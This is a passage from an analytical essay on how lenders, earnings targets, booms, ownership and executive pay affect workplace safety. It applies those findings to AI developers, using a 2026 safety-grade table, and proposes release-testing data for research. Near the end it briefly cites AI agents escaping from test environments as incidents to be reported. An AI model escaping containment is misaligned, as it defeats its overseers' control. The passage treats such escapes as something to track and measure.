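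*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gave lenders more power over them. The paper attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demanded.

These results fit Boeing less well than one might expect, because Boeing was larger than any airline in Rose's study and had plenty of cash for buybacks. Anthropic has been even less short of money since its IPO. The results are more relevant to OpenAI, which still depends on its next funding round.

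### Companies in a boom

The best evidence on growth pressure comes from metal mines. When the price of a metal rises, a mine earns more and can more easily afford safety measures. But each hour of production is also worth more, so the mine loses more income (an opportunity cost) when it stops to repair a machine or train a worker.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used short-term swings in world metal prices to test whether extra cash or the higher cost of stopping production had the stronger effect on safety at US mines. Price rises substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, so the cost of stopping mattered more in a boom. When mines got more cash without a rise in the value of their output, injuries fell.

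An AI developer whose revenue grows by 47 percent in a quarter is in a similar position. It can pay for more safety work than ever, but it also loses more revenue by delaying a release.

*Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?* (Li and Liang, 2022) found the opposite in US manufacturing. When foreign countries lowered their trade barriers and American exports rose, injuries fell by 0.7 percent for every extra $1,000 of exports per worker. The results may differ because the higher demand was likely to last longer in manufacturing. A mining company has reason to hurry while the price is high, but a manufacturer with lasting access to a new market has time to hire people and buy better machines.

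If that explanation is right, AI developers face both situations. Demand for AI has grown for years, which gives them reason to invest in better testing. But a model may be a company's best product for only six months, so the weeks before a release are more like a spike in copper prices.

### Companies close to a financial target

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies by how far their profits were above or below analysts' forecasts. A company that narrowly meets the forecast is more likely to have strained to reach it than one that beats it easily or misses it badly.

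Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company met its forecast or barely beat it. This range comes from the researchers' own summary, which covers 868 companies, in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts the difference at one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27 at other companies.

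The companies with more injuries had both heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, so Caskey and Ozel probably measured schedule pressure as well as cost-cutting pressure. Their comparison can't fully establish the cause, because a company that wins a large order may overwork its staff and, as a result, meet analysts' forecasts without its managers trying to.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The study found that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent by which an airline exceeded or missed its profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident.

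Madsen's result conflicts with Rose's finding that accidents keep falling as profits rise. The two studies cover different airlines and years, and Madsen measured profits against a goal. An airline that has no hope of reaching its goal may have less reason to skimp on safety than one that is close to reaching it.

Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts were present. A company with many analysts may be safer on average but still take risks in a quarter when it can only just reach its forecast.

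If these results carry over to AI developers, Anthropic's managers will be most tempted to rush a release when revenue is slightly short of analysts' forecasts.

### Listed and private owners

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at listed US companies taken off the stock market by private equity firms, which buy whole companies and usually sell them some years later. They matched injury records to 244 companies bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared these companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries. Annual injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent between the four years before a buyout and the four years after.

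The improvement was larger at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big shareholders had traded frequently. Safety may have improved because managers no longer had to meet investors' quarterly expectations. An earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018), made this claim more firmly and found no improvement at companies that had already been private. In the later version, they called any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative because those companies differed in other ways too. Executives they interviewed also said that the new owners monitored operations more closely, which could have reduced injuries without any change in investor pressure.

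Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in US coal mines worsened under publicly listed owners, mostly in the mines whose productivity rose fastest. The decline was also concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to know what managers were doing.

But Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. They attributed this to scrutiny from journalists, who paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies, and from regulators, who inspected those companies more strictly and fined them more for each violation. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

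The gap was fairly small. The online appendix to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* reports an injury rate about 8 percent lower at listed companies, before any adjustment for industry. Companies that choose to list also differ from those that stay private. The buyout and coal studies handle this problem better by following the same workplaces through a change of owner, so they deserve somewhat more weight. However, coal is a single industry, and a buyout changes much more than whether a company is listed.

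The scrutiny that comes with going public would probably add little safety at an AI developer, because journalists covered Anthropic closely while it was private and cover OpenAI closely now. The buyout result doesn't transfer easily either, because a private equity owner controls the whole company and can wait several years, while OpenAI has to persuade a new group of investors every few months.

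### Chief executives paid in options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose that price is $100 and a risky decision will send the share to either $150 or $50. A shareholder who paid $100 could gain or lose $50. The executive gains $50 if the decision works and loses nothing if it fails, because there is no obligation to use the option.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options were more likely to recall products later. According to Public Citizen, a US consumer group, the researchers studied two industries that the Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35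 percent.

A recall is an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. By this measure, Toyota would have looked safer in 2007 because it avoided a wider recall. Boards may also give more stock options to executives whom they already want to take risks.

The link was weaker under founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps partly because founders usually own many ordinary shares, which lose value when a gamble fails. Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, so options may affect those companies less than they would a company like Boeing.

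### From common injuries to rare disasters

| Study | Pressure | Company to which it applies best |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Low profits | Smaller firm short of cash |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Heavy debt or a loss of cash | Mature firm short of cash |
| Charles and colleagues | High value of each hour of production | Growth company with plenty of cash |
| Caskey and Ozel | A profit forecast barely within reach | Listed firm of either kind |
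| Cohn and colleagues | Stock-market ownership | Mature listed firm |
| Wowak and colleagues | Pay that rises with the share price | Firm led by a hired executive |

Most of the measured effects on workplace injuries are between 5 and 15 percent. If growth pressure raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, a 1 in 100 chance would become at most 1.15 in 100. That increase would matter given the stakes, but it is far smaller than the one in the race model, where greater enmity between developers could triple the risk.

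There is little reason to expect the proportion to be the same. Workplace injuries mostly involve falls, strained muscles and contact with machinery, and companies pay for many of them through lost work, insurance and higher wages. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost to the company at very roughly $100,000 per injury. Yet managers under pressure still let injuries rise, and they might neglect safety much more where outsiders would suffer most of the harm. But company leaders pay more attention to a danger that could destroy the company than to a routine workplace hazard.

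Injury rates can also be a poor guide to the risk of disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of such accidents well. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a yearly fall in its models' offensive answers as evidence of safety while their ability to attack computer networks grew.

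Disasters are hard to study directly because they are so rare. Even Rose, with 30 years of data, worked mainly with all accidents combined, because the average airline had a fatal one only about once in six years. If five AI developers each had a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, there would be a 61 percent chance of no disaster in ten years. If growth pressure doubled each developer's annual risk to 2 percent, that chance would still be 36 percent. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the pressure was dangerous.

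### Safety grades for AI developers

The closest thing to direct evidence on AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June, when Anthropic was still private. Grades run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Ownership in early June 2026 | Overall score | Grade (winter 2025 grade) | Risk assessment |
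|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | C+ (C+) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | C (C+) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 2.01 | C (C) | C+ |
| Meta | Listed | 1.32 | D+ (D) | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed | 0.88 | D− (D) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | 0.87 | D− (D−) | F |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed that month | 0.65 | F (D) | D− |
| DeepSeek | Private | 0.47 | F (D) | F |
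| Mistral | Private | 0.33 | F (not graded) | F |

Private developers have both the two best scores and the two worst. The four private developers average 1.44 and the four listed or part-listed ones average 1.27, excluding xAI because its parent's status was changing. Excluding Anthropic as well lowers the private average to 1.03 and reverses the order, so these averages are weak evidence about the effect of ownership.

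The main obstacle is that the effect of ownership is hard to separate from the effect of founders' beliefs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns. Mistral's leaders, according to the institute, often downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Both companies were private, so something else must explain their opposite grades. Founders' beliefs also influence ownership, since people worried about AI are more likely to set up a trust like Anthropic's and to seek investors who will accept it.

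Researchers could compare founders with similar beliefs and different investors if hundreds of companies developed frontier AI, but only a handful do. The nine in the index also differ in country, size and technical ability, so there are more plausible explanations for their grades than companies to test them on.

Following one developer over time avoids some of these problems, as it did in Rose's study of airlines. xAI's grade fell from D to F in the period when SpaceX bought it, but in those months xAI also went through the Grok image scandal and, for the first time, did not answer the institute's survey. Meta's grade rose without a change of owner.

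The experts based the grades mostly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. One of the 37 indicators also assesses whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so the index partly counts ownership as safety. The risk assessment grades don't include that indicator, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ on them. The three have very different owners, so either ownership has little effect on their testing or a letter grade is too coarse to show the effect.

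The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades partly to offset competitive pressure by giving companies a reputation to protect. That may improve safety, but it also encourages companies to work on whatever the experts can see.

### Data for a real test

Researchers could rely less on companies' own descriptions if they compared how models behave. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents. Models with openly available weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) did worst. Researchers could use a tracker like this to measure outcomes the same way for every developer, though they would have to separate the effect of financial pressure from that of releasing the weights.

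Researchers would also need to know about dangerous events that did not end in disaster, such as agents escaping from a test environment. Companies would have to use a common definition of these events and report how many hours their agents ran, because a developer with ten times as many agents will have more escapes. Voluntary disclosure isn't enough, because according to California, OpenAI had not made most of its incidents public. Rose similarly warned that the most safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents and therefore look less safe.

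The most useful records would probably cover testing before each release. For every model, a developer could record the planned and actual release dates, how long outside testers had, whether they asked for more time, and whether it released the version they had tested. Researchers could then measure financial pressure at the time of release from the company's cash, the date of its next funding round, and the gap between its actual and forecast revenue.

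Model releases are more frequent than disasters, so they give researchers more data. Suppose five developers each released eight models a year for three years, for a total of 120 releases. If half came under strong financial pressure that shortened testing by five days, and testing times typically varied by about ten days, researchers would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the effect. They would need more releases if a company's testing times were similar from one model to the next. They would also have to compare releases from the same developer, so that they did not mistake a founder's caution for the effect of a patient investor.

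Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, so shorter tests would not prove that the models were more dangerous. Researchers could check whether developers later found more serious faults in the models they had tested for less time. Developers already hold most of the necessary records, and outside evaluators with the access Amodei has promised could collect them without publishing trade secrets.
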